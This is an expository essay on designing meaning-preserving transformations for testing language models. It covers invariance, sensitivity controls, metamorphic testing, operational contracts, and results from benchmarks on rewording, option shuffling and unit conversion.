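# Choosing Meaning-Preserving Transformations for Testing a Language Model

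## What a test of meaning-preserving changes measures

In a test of meaning-preserving changes, an evaluator puts the same question to a language model in several forms and compares the answers. The forms may differ in wording, layout, notation, units or the order of the options, but the evaluator judges that they all have the same right answer. If the model's answer changes, it depends on something other than the question's meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied such changes to popular benchmarks and found that a single change was enough to alter the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

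Suppose a multiple-choice question is "Which is larger, 2^100 or 10^30?", with 2^100 as option A and 10^30 as option B. The right answer is 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30. An evaluator could reword the question ("Of 2^100 and 10^30, which is the greater number?"), swap the options so that 10^30 becomes A and 2^100 becomes B, or keep the order and rename the labels from A and B to P and Q. None of these changes affects which number is larger.

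The question in its original form is the *canonical item*. A *transformation* is a rule for rewriting an item, and the rewritten item is a *variant*. Transformations of the same kind form a *family*. Rewording belongs to the paraphrase family, shuffling to the reordering family, and replacing A and B with P and Q to the symbol-renaming family. A canonical item and all its variants form an *orbit*, which has four members in this example. The *invariance set* is the finite list of transformations that the evaluator says should not change the answer, and here it contains three.

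Each item has its own orbit, while the invariance set covers the whole test. If all three transformations applied to every item in a test of 500 questions, the evaluator would have 500 orbits and 2,000 prompts. In practice, some transformations don't fit some items. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) rewrote the quantities in 3,600 arithmetic word problems as fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or other units. This produced only 8,600 prompts because not every rewrite fit every problem. For example, a problem must contain a proportion for the percentage rewrite to apply.

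### Correctness, invariance and sensitivity

Correctness, invariance and sensitivity are three desirable properties of a model that are easy to confuse. *Correctness* means that the model gives the right answer to a particular form. *Invariance* means that it gives the same answer to every form in the orbit, whether or not that answer is right. *Sensitivity* means that its answer changes when the meaning does. Testing sensitivity requires a question from outside the orbit, called a *meaning-changing control*, which is made with a small edit that changes the correct answer. In the item above, replacing "larger" with "smaller" keeps the numbers the same but changes the correct answer to 10^30.

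Suppose that four imaginary models each follow a simple rule. Their answers, recorded by the number chosen and not by its letter, would be these:

| The model's rule | Original | Reworded | Options shuffled | Labels renamed | Control ("smaller") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what the question asks | 2^100 | 2^100 | 2^100 | 2^100 | 10^30 |
| Pick the power of ten | 10^30 | 10^30 | 10^30 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
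| Pick the larger exponent | 2^100 | 2^100 | 2^100 | 2^100 | 2^100 |
| Pick the first option | 2^100 | 2^100 | 10^30 | 2^100 | 2^100 |

The model that picks the power of ten is perfectly invariant but wrong on every form in the orbit. It gets the control right by accident, so an evaluator who scored the control alone would give it credit. Comparing the control with the orbit reveals the problem, because the model's answer is the same for both.

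The model that picks the larger exponent is harder to detect. It gets perfect scores for both correctness and invariance without comparing the two numbers, so only the control detects it. The model that picks the first option answers the canonical item correctly, and a benchmark with no variants would count it as right. Shuffling the options produces a *flip*, a change from a right to a wrong answer (or the reverse) between two forms of one item.

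Let y be the right answer and f(v) the model's answer to form v, after an *answer normaliser* (code that converts differently written answers to a common format) has been applied. Atta-Duncan defines orbit correctness as f(v) = y for every form v in the orbit. Orbit invariance requires only that the normaliser can parse every answer and that f(v) = f(w) for every pair of forms v and w. Orbit correctness therefore implies orbit invariance, but an invariant model can give the same wrong answer to every form.

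The systems tested on Atta-Duncan's arithmetic problems hardly ever gave the same wrong answer to every form of a problem. The five systems answered 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems correctly in their original form and 84.8% to 98.1% correctly in every form. Each gave the same wrong answer throughout on at most 0.3% of the problems. But the systems nearly always solved these problems, and the answers were numbers, so there were many possible wrong answers and a system was unlikely to give the same one each time. When a question has only two options, a fixed preference for one of them is enough to produce the same wrong answer every time.

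*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) gave models mathematical statements in several equivalent wordings and asked whether each was true. Its "invariance gap" for a statement is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of wordings that the model gets right. The gap is largest, at 0.5, when the model gets half of them right, and it is zero when the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Every theorem in the set is true, so a model that always answered "false" would have no gap. The paper relies mainly on the share of theorems that a model gets right in every wording. It prefers this measure because the gap is calculated from p alone, so any correlation across models between gap and accuracy follows from the algebra and is not a discovery about the models. A model that always answered "false" would score zero on this measure, but one that always answered "true" would score 100%. Adding some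 false statements as controls would fix this.

### Testing without the right answer

Software testers were checking one output against another before language models existed. In software testing, an *oracle* is a means of determining the correct output, and many programs have no practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. The tester takes an input that the program appears to have handled correctly, derives a new input from it, and checks whether the two outputs satisfy a relation that must hold if the program is correct.

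*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026), a paper on testing encryption software, illustrates this kind of test with the sine function. The tester runs the program on some number x and then on π − x. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x), the outputs should be equal, apart from rounding. If they aren't, the program has a bug, and the tester can know this without knowing what sin(x) is. Equal outputs prove much less, because a program that returned 0 for every input would also pass, as would one that doubled every sine, just like the model that always picks the power of ten.

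One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester can't check by hand that no shorter path exists, but can ask for the route in the opposite direction and check that the distance is the same. (The path may differ, since two routes can tie.) This check is valid only if every link runs both ways. In a network with one-way streets, the return trip may be longer, so a difference in distance would not be evidence of a fault in the program. Even when the relation comes directly from mathematics, the tester has to ask first whether it applies to the input.

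Another of their examples is a program that solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b. Swapping two of the equations must not change the solution. Swapping two columns of A, which reorders the unknowns, must swap the matching entries of the solution. In a worked case with three equations, a faulty program returned the correct solution, (0, 0, 1/3). After the tester swapped two of the equations, it reported that there was no solution. Checking the first solution against the equations would not have revealed the fault, because that solution was correct.

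Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question works like the column swap. In the example about 2^100, the right number stays the same while its letter moves from A to B. If an evaluator compares letters, a model that answers "A" both times will look consistent, although it has picked two different numbers, and a model that correctly moves from "A" to "B" will look inconsistent. Any test that expects the answer to stay the same needs to define what counts as the answer.

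Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the approach to systems that process language. Their method, CheckList, has three types of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* is a batch of simple examples with known answers, such as sentences of the pattern "I didn't love the food" for a system that judges whether a text is positive or negative.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the output alone. In tweets addressed to airlines, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced one place name with another, and Google's commercial sentiment model failed in 20.8% of cases.
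- A *directional expectation test* makes a change whose effect on the output is known, at least in its direction. When they added phrases such as "You are lame." to the tweets, the sentiment score should not have gone up. Google's model raised it, by more than the 0.1 that they allowed for noise, in 34.6% of cases.

Only the minimum functionality test needs labelled examples. The other two compare outputs with each other, as in metamorphic testing, and so they run on any pile of tweets. Some directional tests go further than a direction and name the new answer. For a system that decides whether two questions are duplicates, Ribeiro and colleagues took "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" and changed England to Turkey in one of them only. The two questions are then no longer duplicates, and a system that still says they are has missed the change.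 That is a meaning-changing control in the sense used above. (Educational testing has a relative of the invariance test in parallel forms, versions of an exam that examiners design to be interchangeable, and Thomas and Thomas take their count of theorems right in every wording from that tradition.)

### Where the equivalences come from

Chen and colleagues could take their relations from graph theory and linear algebra, but there is no ready list of such relations for natural language. Ribeiro and colleagues' place-name edits show why one would be hard to draw up. Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet changes what the tweet says but not whether the writer is pleased with the airline, so it is a fair invariance test for a sentiment model. When a model has to compare two questions, replacing England with Turkey in one of them changes the right answer. Whether the same kind of edit belongs in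 the invariance set or among the controls therefore depends on the task.

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) defines a mapping from prompts to prompts as an invariance mapping if an ideal model would give equivalent outputs before and after it. Someone has to choose the equivalence relation, which might be sameness of form, meaning, final answer, or the whole distribution of outputs. The definition is clear but hard to apply, because evaluators have no ideal model to consult and must use their own judgement instead.

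Evaluators differ on which changes preserve meaning. Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing the model needs to answer. This definition includes typos and stray spaces, which suits their purpose. Taken literally, it would also include changing 10^30 to 10^29 in a comparison with 2^100, because 2^100 is still the larger number, though few people would call this the same question.

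Thomas and Thomas instead ask for statements that are logically equivalent and have the same truth value. This is mostly a firmer criterion for the rewordings they use, but logic alone doesn't settle which statements belong together. Given the axioms of arithmetic, any two provable statements are equivalent, so "2^100 is larger than 10^30" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4", yet nobody would put those two in one orbit. Somebody has to decide which ways of getting from one statement to another count as mere rewriting.

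Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, face that decision in perhaps the most favourable setting, because they study models that write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's rewriting steps can lose information. For example, one step turns x > 1 into x > 0, and no step can reverse it. Olejniczak and colleagues therefore treat two statements as equivalent only if the permitted steps lead from each to the other. They cannot list every sound rewrite, so they test a manageable subset and treat the variation they find as a lower bound on how far a model falls short of the ideal.

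The same asymmetry applies to any invariance set. If a model changes its answer under a listed transformation that really does preserve the question, it also fails the ideal of answering alike under every rewrite that preserves the question. If the model passes, the result covers only the listed transformations. A different list might have given a different result, and might also have changed which model looked more consistent. When Thomas and Thomas turned comparisons around, writing 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0, GPT-4o never failed and Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the time. When they replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 6% to 8%. The English language doesn't determine which of these families to test, so the evaluator has to choose the equivalences, say what each is supposed to preserve, and take responsibility if they turn out to be wrong.

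## Writing down what each transformation must preserve

An evaluator who has to answer for a list of equivalences should be able to state what each transformation leaves unchanged. "The meaning" is too vague, because people who agree on that phrase may have at least five different things in mind:

- Both forms have the same right answer.
- Both forms have the same truth conditions, so they would share a right answer in any situation and not only in the actual one.
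- A named rule of logic or mathematics leads from either form to the other.
- A competent reader would take both forms to request the same thing and to take the same things for granted.
- Both forms are equally hard and call for the same method.

These criteria disagree about quite ordinary pairs of questions:

| Pair | Same answer | Same truth conditions | Linked by a rule | Same reading | Same difficulty and method |
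|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" / "Who wrote *Macbeth*?" | Yes | No | No | No | Roughly |
| "What is 6 × 7?" / "What is 40 + 2?" | Yes | Yes, trivially | Only by working out both | No | No |
| "Is 91 prime?" / "Does 91 have exactly two positive divisors?" | Yes | Yes | Yes, by definition | Yes, for a reader who knows the definition | Perhaps not |
| "Are cats mammals?" / "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?" | Yes | Yes | Yes, by double negation | Doubtful | No |
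| "What is 6 × 7?" / "Do you know what 6 × 7 is?" | Yes, if the answer key has 42 for both | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "How many pencils are in 3 boxes of 12?" / "How many pencils are in 7 boxes of 48?" | No | No | No | No | Same method, harder sum |

### The same answer or the same truth conditions

Romanou and colleagues call their same-answer criterion behavioural because it depends on the output a model ought to give, not on what happens inside the model. A typo can make a model split a word into quite different tokens (the pieces of text it processes), so two prompts that look almost alike to a person may be very different inputs to the model. They accept this because a user who makes a typo still expects the same answer. But under their criterion, an evaluator could also replace *Hamlet* with *Macbeth* in a question about who wrote the play, since the answer is Shakespeare either way.

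Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, require a transformation to preserve truth conditions. This rules out swapping the titles, because the two questions would have different answers if Marlowe had written *Macbeth*. They rewrote three benchmarks in two ways and tested 23 models on the results. For the lexical version, a language model replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, it rearranged sentences, for instance from active to passive, and was supposed to leave the words alone. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the synonyms lowered the models' scores by 7.72 percentage points on average, and the rearrangements lowered them by 1.64.

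One of the paper's examples casts some doubt on the larger figure. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". The lexical version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and changes a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but "hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, and replacing each word of a name with a synonym doesn't produce another name for the same thing. The correct letter is still D, and a reader who knows Maslow can probably guess it. Even so, part of the 7.72 points may come from lost terminology rather than sensitivity to wording, and an average can't separate the two.

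This criterion is too coarse for mathematical questions, just as logical equivalence is too coarse for provable statements. "What is 6 × 7?" and "What is 40 + 2?" have the same truth conditions, but only the first tests multiplication.

### Equivalence by a named rule

Thomas and Thomas use a finer criterion, naming the rule that connects the two forms. They sort their rewordings of theorems into eight families and assign each family to one of three tiers by how certain the equivalence is. In tier 1, a formal rule guarantees the equivalence. In tier 2, it holds only in the right context, such as for a particular kind of number. Tier 3 is for rules of thumb about English, which a person has to check.

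| Family | Tier | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, wording | 2 | Synonyms | "equals" → "is the same as" |
| F2, quantifiers | 2 | Scope of "every" and "any" | "every number divides 0" → "for any number n, n divides 0" |
| F3, active and passive | 2 | Converse relation | "n divides 0" → "0 is divisible by n" |
| F4, notation | 1 | Uniform substitution | n mod n → n % n |
| F5, connectives | 3 | Rule of thumb | "if and only if" → "exactly when" |
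| F6, order of comparison | 1 | Definition of ≥ | √x ≥ 0 → 0 ≤ √x |
| F7, unpacking a definition | 1 | Replacing a term with its definition | "prime" → "has exactly two positive divisors" |
| F8, equivalent in another idiom | 1 | A proven "if and only if" | "n is even" → "n ≡ 0 (mod 2)" |

The context that tier 2 depends on is easy to lose. One of the theorems states that the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. The formal version applies to ordered number systems, such as the real numbers, but the English rewording had only "a number". Claude answered that the statement was false and gave the imaginary number i as a counterexample, since |i|² is 1 and i² is −1. In tier 3, "exactly when" can replace "if and only if", but using it in place of a plain "if" adds the converse. Thomas and Thomas found errors of this sort in 7 of the 15 connective rewordings they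 audited.

Even in tier 1, the guarantee covers the rule and not any particular sentence. The Lean proof checker had verified all 103 original theorems, but GPT-4o wrote the 657 rewordings, and Thomas and Thomas supply only 18 Lean proofs about examples of them. One theorem concerns commutative monoids, structures in which addition is associative, has a zero and gives the same result in either order. When GPT-4o spelled out this definition, it left out the condition about order and wrongly added that every element has an inverse. The reworded question was whether a + b = b + a. These changes made the correct answer false instead of true, and every model that Thomas and Thomas tested answered false.

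The opening example in their paper presents "√x > 0 for every real x" and "0 ≤ √x for every real x" as equivalent, but the first is false because √0 is 0. The second is true under Lean's convention that the square root of a negative number is 0. The > is probably a misprint, since the paper uses ≥ elsewhere. As printed, the pair would make a good meaning-changing control.

It is safer to apply the rule to the formal logic before writing the English. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) starts with formal premises and a formal query, uses a replacement rule to turn them into an equivalent set, and translates both versions into English by the same procedure. The equivalence therefore doesn't depend on how well a language model paraphrases, although the translation can still introduce errors. One of the paper's test sets uses a randomly chosen rule for each reasoning step. Even advanced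 models lost substantial accuracy on the transformed items.

### What a reader takes the question to ask

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on rules of logic, such as double negation and contraposition (turning "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P"). Its benchmark has 350 groups of equivalent questions in seven categories. The inconsistency it measured came mainly from negation-heavy operations rather than surface rewording. In its leading example, the question about cats, the paper treats a model as contradicting itself if it answers "Yes" to the plain question and "No" to the version with two negations.

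That depends on how one reads the second question. English speakers often use a negative question to seek agreement, so someone who asks "Is it not the case that Paris is in France?" expects a yes. If the question about cats is read the same way, it invites agreement that cats are not mammals, and the right reply is "No". The paper prints each "not" in capitals, which favours the literal reading, but a reader could answer "No" without making a mistake in logic. A statement with two negations, to be marked true or false, would avoid the problem.

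Readers also notice what a question takes for granted. "Has the factory stopped dumping waste in the river?" presupposes that the factory used to do so. "Did the factory use to dump waste in the river, and has it now stopped?" asks about both parts. If the factory did dump waste, the two questions have the same answer. If it never did, the answer to the second is "no", while a sensible person would reject the first question. Theories of presupposition differ on whether this counts as a difference in truth conditions, but an evaluator only needs to know that a good answer to one form may be a bad answer to the other.

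Two questions can also differ in literal meaning but call for the same answer. "Yes" is a correct literal answer to "Do you know what 6 × 7 is?", but anyone who asks it wants to hear "42". A test of an assistant for the public could reasonably treat it as a variant of "What is 6 × 7?", while a test of literal reading could not. People disagree more seriously about whether other changes preserve meaning, such as describing an outcome as an avoided loss instead of a gain.

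### The same difficulty, or only the same method

"Is 91 prime?" and "Does 91 have exactly two positive divisors?" are equivalent questions, but they don't require quite the same knowledge. Someone who has forgotten what "prime" means can still answer the second by finding that 91 has four divisors (1, 7, 13 and 91). In Thomas and Thomas's tests, GPT-4o failed on unpacked definitions more than twice as often as on any of the families F1 to F3. This could be because the model is sensitive to the form of a question or because the longer form adds a step, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone. Errors on double negation, which people also find hard, are ambiguous in the same way.

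Requiring every transformation to preserve difficulty would be too strict. It would exclude many transformations worth testing, and an evaluator rarely knows in advance how hard a variant will be for a particular model. Allowing differences in difficulty and recording where they are likely is more practical. A model that changes its answer after a double negation is still unreliable for users who write that way, but the change is weaker evidence that it relied on surface patterns all along, because the double negation may have made the question harder.

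Some tests keep the method and change the question. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) builds variants of grade-school word problems from templates. Kostić and colleagues report that it found models were strongly sensitive to surface changes, especially changed numbers. Renaming the child in a problem is a surface change, but changing a number makes it a different question. If 3 boxes of 12 pencils become 7 boxes of 48, the answer goes from 36 to 336. The test usefully shows whether a model can apply a method to a different question, but a wrong answer to the second question doesn't contradict its answer to the first.

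The new sum is also harder, so a failure of arithmetic can be mistaken for a failure of reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic and accounts for this with a rough measure of the total load of numbers in a problem. For five models, the effect of the variants then disappeared under every change of prompt the study tried. The study covered only open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and no recent ones, so larger or newer models may behave differently. Its objection to comparing easier sums with harder ones still applies to any model.

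Other work varies in how clearly it separates these cases. *ASyMOB*, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, lists numeric changes and equivalence-preserving changes as different kinds of transformation. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, discusses under robustness some edits that swap the known and unknown quantities in a problem and others that change the logic needed to solve it. For example, a swap could produce the question "Given 36 pencils in 3 boxes, how many are in each?" A model that can't answer it has a weakness in division, but the failure doesn't show whether the model treats equivalent questions alike.

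### The fields of a contract

No single criterion suits every test, so the evaluator should write down which one applies to each transformation and what follows from it. This written statement is the *operational contract*. It has nine fields:

- The *purpose* is what the evaluator wants to learn, such as whether a chatbot can cope with the way the public types.
- The *declared irrelevance* is the feature that may vary without affecting the answer. It depends on the purpose. A spelling mistake is irrelevant to a geography question, but it is the whole point of a proofreading exercise.
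- The *eligibility condition* determines which items the transformation may touch. Kostić and colleagues ran a parser over each sentence to find its subject, object and other main parts, and attempted a rearrangement only if the sentence had the parts that it needed.
- The *rewrite rule* should be exact enough for someone else to repeat. Romanou and colleagues give their typo generator a 50% chance of altering each word, and their padding rule adds five characters at each end of the text. A rule that combines two changes also needs to fix their order, because Romanou and colleagues got different results from one model when they applied the same two changes the other way round.
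- The *expected output relation* is how the answer to the variant should relate to the answer to the original. They may have to be identical, or to differ in a known way.
- The *answer normaliser* needs an exact description, because its strictness affects the result. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage, synonyms cost Llama-3.3-70B 5.1 points when Kostić and colleagues required an exact match and 1.9 when they scored similarity of meaning.
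- The *validation* is the evidence that the variants really meet the contract, whether it comes from code, human readers or both.
- The *exclusions* are parts of an eligible item that the rule must leave alone. Romanou and colleagues protected equations from typos. Kostić and colleagues protected the words in each SQuAD passage that form the answer, since a synonym there would have made the answer key wrong.
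- The *version* identifies the exact contract, code and data behind a result.

The expected output relation needs the most thought. Mohri and colleagues describe an ideal model as one that gives the same distribution of answers to a question and to its paraphrase. Suppose a model answers "42" in 90 of 100 attempts at the original and in 60 of 100 attempts at the paraphrase. It passes a test that compares only the most common answers, but it fails Mohri and colleagues' stricter one. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) measures how similar the written reasoning is, as well as the final answer. This is demanding because two sound solutions can take different routes. If the contract requires similar reasoning, the evaluator should be ready to explain why a different but correct route counts against the model.

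A transformation that changes the right answer needs a contract as well. Thomas and Thomas wrote a false counterpart to each of 50 theorems by making one small edit, such as dropping a condition or moving a boundary by one, and gave a counterexample for each. They then reworded both the true and false versions, which produced 316 true items and 350 false ones. A model that always answered "true" would score 50% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true items and on false ones. Claude Sonnet scored 93.2% and Claude Haiku 89.3%. Both were also more consistent on the false theorems than on the true ones, so a habit of answering "true" doesn't fully explain their inconsistency on the true ones.

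### Two contracts filled in

Option shuffling changes the letter of the right answer in a known way. Take the question "Which planet is nearest the Sun?" with the options A Mercury, B Venus, C Earth and D Mars. One permutation moves A to C, B to A, C to D and D to B, so the variant reads A Venus, B Mars, C Mercury and D Earth. In general, the option in position i moves to position π(i), so a right answer in position k moves to position π(k). When the model picks position m in the variant, the normaliser converts this to π⁻¹(m), the position where that option began. Here it converts "C" to "A", Mercury's original position.

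For the paraphrase, it's best to specify one kind of rewording rather than give an instruction as broad as "reword the question." The contract in the right-hand column covers only the change from active to passive, such as from "Which company built the bridge?" to "By which company was the bridge built?"

| Field | Option shuffling | Active to passive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the choice depends on an option's position | Find out whether the answer depends on the grammar of the question |
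| Declared irrelevance | The order of the options and the letter beside each | Active or passive voice |
| Eligibility condition | Four options, one of them correct; no option mentions another option or a position | The main clause has a subject, a transitive verb and an object, with no negation, number or word such as "every" or "some" |
| Rewrite rule | Keep the letters A to D in place and move the texts according to a stored list of permutations | Make the main clause passive, changing only what the grammar requires |
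| Expected output relation | The same option text, under its new letter | The same answer |
| Answer normaliser | Read the letter and convert it to the option's original position | Ignore capitals, final full stops, articles and an opening "by" |
| Validation | Code confirms that the four texts are unchanged and that the answer key has moved | Two people answer both forms and look for any difference in what they ask |
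| Exclusions | The question itself and any worked examples in the prompt | Names, quotations, technical terms and subordinate clauses |
| Version | Shuffle 1.0, with the list of permutations | Passive 1.0, with the rewriting model and its instructions |

The eligibility conditions prevent some errors that a rewriting program would otherwise make without warning. When answer options are shuffled, "None of the above" changes meaning if it moves to the top of the list, and "both A and B" refers to different options. Rewriting a sentence in the passive can change the scope of its quantifiers. "Everyone in the room speaks two languages" allows each person to speak a different pair, but "Two languages are spoken by everyone in the room" suggests that they share the same two.

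The normaliser for the passive has to remove "by" because a model might reply "Acme" to the active question and "By Acme" to the passive one. An exact comparison would count these as different answers, although only the grammar differs.

### Metamorphic relations and InvariantBench

"Operational contract" is not a standard term, but its meaning is similar to that of "contract" in programming, which is what a piece of code requires of its input and guarantees about its output. The closest established idea is the metamorphic relation, which a tester checks in metamorphic testing. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* applies that term to agents built on language models and divides the relations into structural, verbosity and contextual ones. A metamorphic relation corresponds to the contract's rewrite rule and expected output relation, together with any condition on when it holds. When a tester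 reverses a route through a network, the transformation can be validated with graph theory, and the two distances are easy to compare. A paraphrase has no comparable theory to validate it, and its outputs are harder to compare, so its contract needs more fields.

In *InvariantBench*, Wasi, Khan and colleagues require the equivalent forms of a problem to meet a "strict invariance contract". The benchmark contains 1,200 seed problems with four equivalent forms each. The problems come from 16 tasks in three families of reasoning, and the forms vary along 12 "invariance axes". Among the 15 models they tested, accuracy fell by 1–5% for strong models and by more than 10 percentage points for smaller ones. The rate of "full consistency" was below 5% for most models, above 48% for the best and above 98% for humans.

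These figures are hard to reconcile. The abstract doesn't define full consistency, but the term most naturally means that a model gets all four forms of a problem right. If a model does so for fewer than 5% of the problems, its average accuracy over the four forms can't exceed about 76%, and it could come near that figure only by making exactly one mistake in almost every problem. If the mistakes fell at random, accuracy would be about 47%, because 0.47 to the fourth power is roughly 0.05. Thomas and Thomas found that a model's mistakes tend to cluster in the same theorems, and such clustering would imply an even lower accuracy.

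If a model also counts as consistent when it gives the same wrong answer four times, the share of problems with four right answers would be even smaller. On either reading, most of the models would probably be getting at least half the forms wrong, yet the abstract draws its conclusion about models with "high base accuracy". The problems may be very hard, or full consistency may require more than four right answers, such as agreement across several axes at once. The fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the abstract gives it as a percentage for strong models and in percentage points for smaller ones. The 5% and 48% can't be compared with consistency rates from other benchmarks until the definition of full consistency is clear.

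## Converting units and rewriting numbers

Some transformations can preserve a question's meaning exactly. A length of 330 centimetres is 3.3 metres by definition, and 0.75 equals 3/4 by arithmetic, so code can write both forms of a question and guarantee that they have the same answer. Atta-Duncan's benchmark of arithmetic word problems uses this method throughout.

### Starting from the calculation

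The rewriting studies described so far mostly start from a written question, but Atta-Duncan starts from a calculation recorded in five parts: the operation, its input numbers, the kind of quantity, the unit of the answer, and the answer. In one example, the operation is multiplication, the inputs are 11 and 3.3, the quantity is length, the unit is metres, and the answer is 36.3. Code then turns the calculation into a question in English. In the original form, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 3.3 metres long, and the question is what their total length is in metres. In the unit-conversion variant, each board is 330 centimetres long, but the answer must still be in metres.

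Both forms come from the same calculation, so nobody has to check that they are equivalent. The code stores every number as a ratio of whole numbers (36.3 is 363/10) because computers normally hold decimals only approximately. In many programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so an exact comparison with 0.3 fails.

There are five families, and each has an eligibility condition that keeps the rewrite exact:

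| Family | Example | Eligibility condition | Problems it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.5 → 1/2 | The denominator has no prime factors except 2 and 5 | Five of the six types |
| Scientific notation | 8230 → 8.23 × 10³ | A whole number that three significant digits express exactly | Adding large volumes |
| Percentages | 0.25 → 25% | A proportion between 0 and 1 | Part of a container's capacity |
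| Number words | 12 → twelve | A whole-number multiplier from 2 to 12 | Repeated lengths, such as the boards |
| Unit conversion | 2 m → 200 cm | A smaller unit with an exact conversion on a fixed list | Four of the six types |

The condition on fractions excludes 1/3, which has no finite decimal form. Rounding it to 0.33 would change a third of 300 litres from 100 litres to 99. Similarly, rewriting 8,234 as 8.23 × 10³ changes its value to 8,230.

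The 8,600 prompts consist of 3,600 originals and 5,000 variants, 1,000 from each family. The families cover different types of problem. Scientific notation occurs only in additions, so a low score there could come from the notation, the type of problem or the combination. The only unit conversions are between millilitres and litres, metres and kilometres, and centimetres and metres. These all just move the decimal point, so the results don't extend to conversions involving inches or minutes.

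The number words stop at twelve, and larger ones can be much harder. In *NUMCoT*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested models that are now old on numbers up to the trillions. ChatGPT converted digits to words correctly 98% of the time in English but only 68% in Chinese. Most errors in these conversions were in magnitude, such as reading hundreds of millions as billions. English names large numbers in groups of three digits and Chinese in groups of four. A contract for number words should therefore state the range and the language.

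### Results for five systems

Atta-Duncan ran the prompts on five open-weight systems, two of which are the same Qwen model compressed to different degrees. As reported earlier, all five got fewer problems right in every form than in the original form alone. The gap was smallest for GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.5 percentage points, and largest for Mistral Small 4, at 12.1. The percentage of correct answers in each family was as follows:

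| System | Unit conversion | Fractions | Percentages | Number words | Scientific notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.7 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 88.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

These figures are hard to interpret without the scores on the same problems in their original form. Mistral Small 4 scored 91.4% on problems with percentages, nearly the same as the 91.6% it scored when those problems used decimals. Converting units, however, lowered its score from 98.0% to 69.9%. Fractions lowered the scores of every system except GPT-OSS-20B by between 6.1 and 9.3 points.

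Mistral Small 4 got the boards problem wrong. It correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3 metres. In 265 of its 301 failures on unit conversion, its answer was off by an exact power of ten: a factor of 10 in 96 cases, 100 in 70 and 1,000 in 99.

Atta-Duncan notes that this pattern would arise if the model carried the number of smaller units into the answer without converting it. That explanation fits the boards and could account for the other errors by factors of 100 and 1,000. It doesn't account for the 96 errors by a factor of 10, because no two units on the list differ by that factor. In those cases the model may have tried to convert the number and misplaced the decimal point.

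Problems about part of a container's capacity and problems about repeated lengths produced 253 of the 265 errors. Mistral Small 4 was right on only 61.0% of the capacity problems and 44.3% of the repeated-length problems, compared with 98.0% of those about combined volumes and 93.5% of those about differences in distance. The two harder types involve multiplication, but they also differ from the others in wording, so multiplication may not be the cause. The overall score also depends on how many problems of each type the benchmark includes. It has 300 of each harder type and 200 of each easier one, and with equal numbers the score would have been 74.2%.

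Mistral Small 4 also wrote very little on these problems, with a median response of 11 tokens for unit conversion and 109 for fractions. Atta-Duncan had switched off its reasoning mode. More written working might have helped. When Xu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to English questions about units, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 77.3%. The same sentence lowered its accuracy at turning English number words into digits from 100% to 68%. Such an instruction can help one family and harm another, so the evaluator should keep it the same for every form and report it with the results.

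### When the scorer causes the drop

The results for scientific notation looked far worse at first. Atta-Duncan's prompt required a last line containing the word FINAL, a number and a unit, but it didn't specify how to write the number. The answer normaliser accepted 14940, 14,940 and 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, a format the systems often used when the question used scientific notation. Under this strict scoring, accuracy ranged from 0.5% to 34.7%.

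Atta-Duncan then applied a fixed set of clean-up rules to the rejected answers. The rules removed bold type and similar formatting, accepted the word FINAL in any capitalisation, and changed "× 10^4" to "e4". Atta-Duncan ran the same normaliser on the cleaned answers, and accuracy rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Mistral Small 4 moved from last place (0.5%) to first (99.6%).

Most of the remaining failures weren't wrong answers either. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B hit the 1,024-token limit on 85 and 110 of the 1,000 problems. Across the five systems, only 2 to 12 answers per 1,000 contained a readable number that was wrong. The scorer therefore caused most of the apparent collapse, and an evaluator who looked only at the strict scores would have wrongly reported that the models failed at arithmetic.

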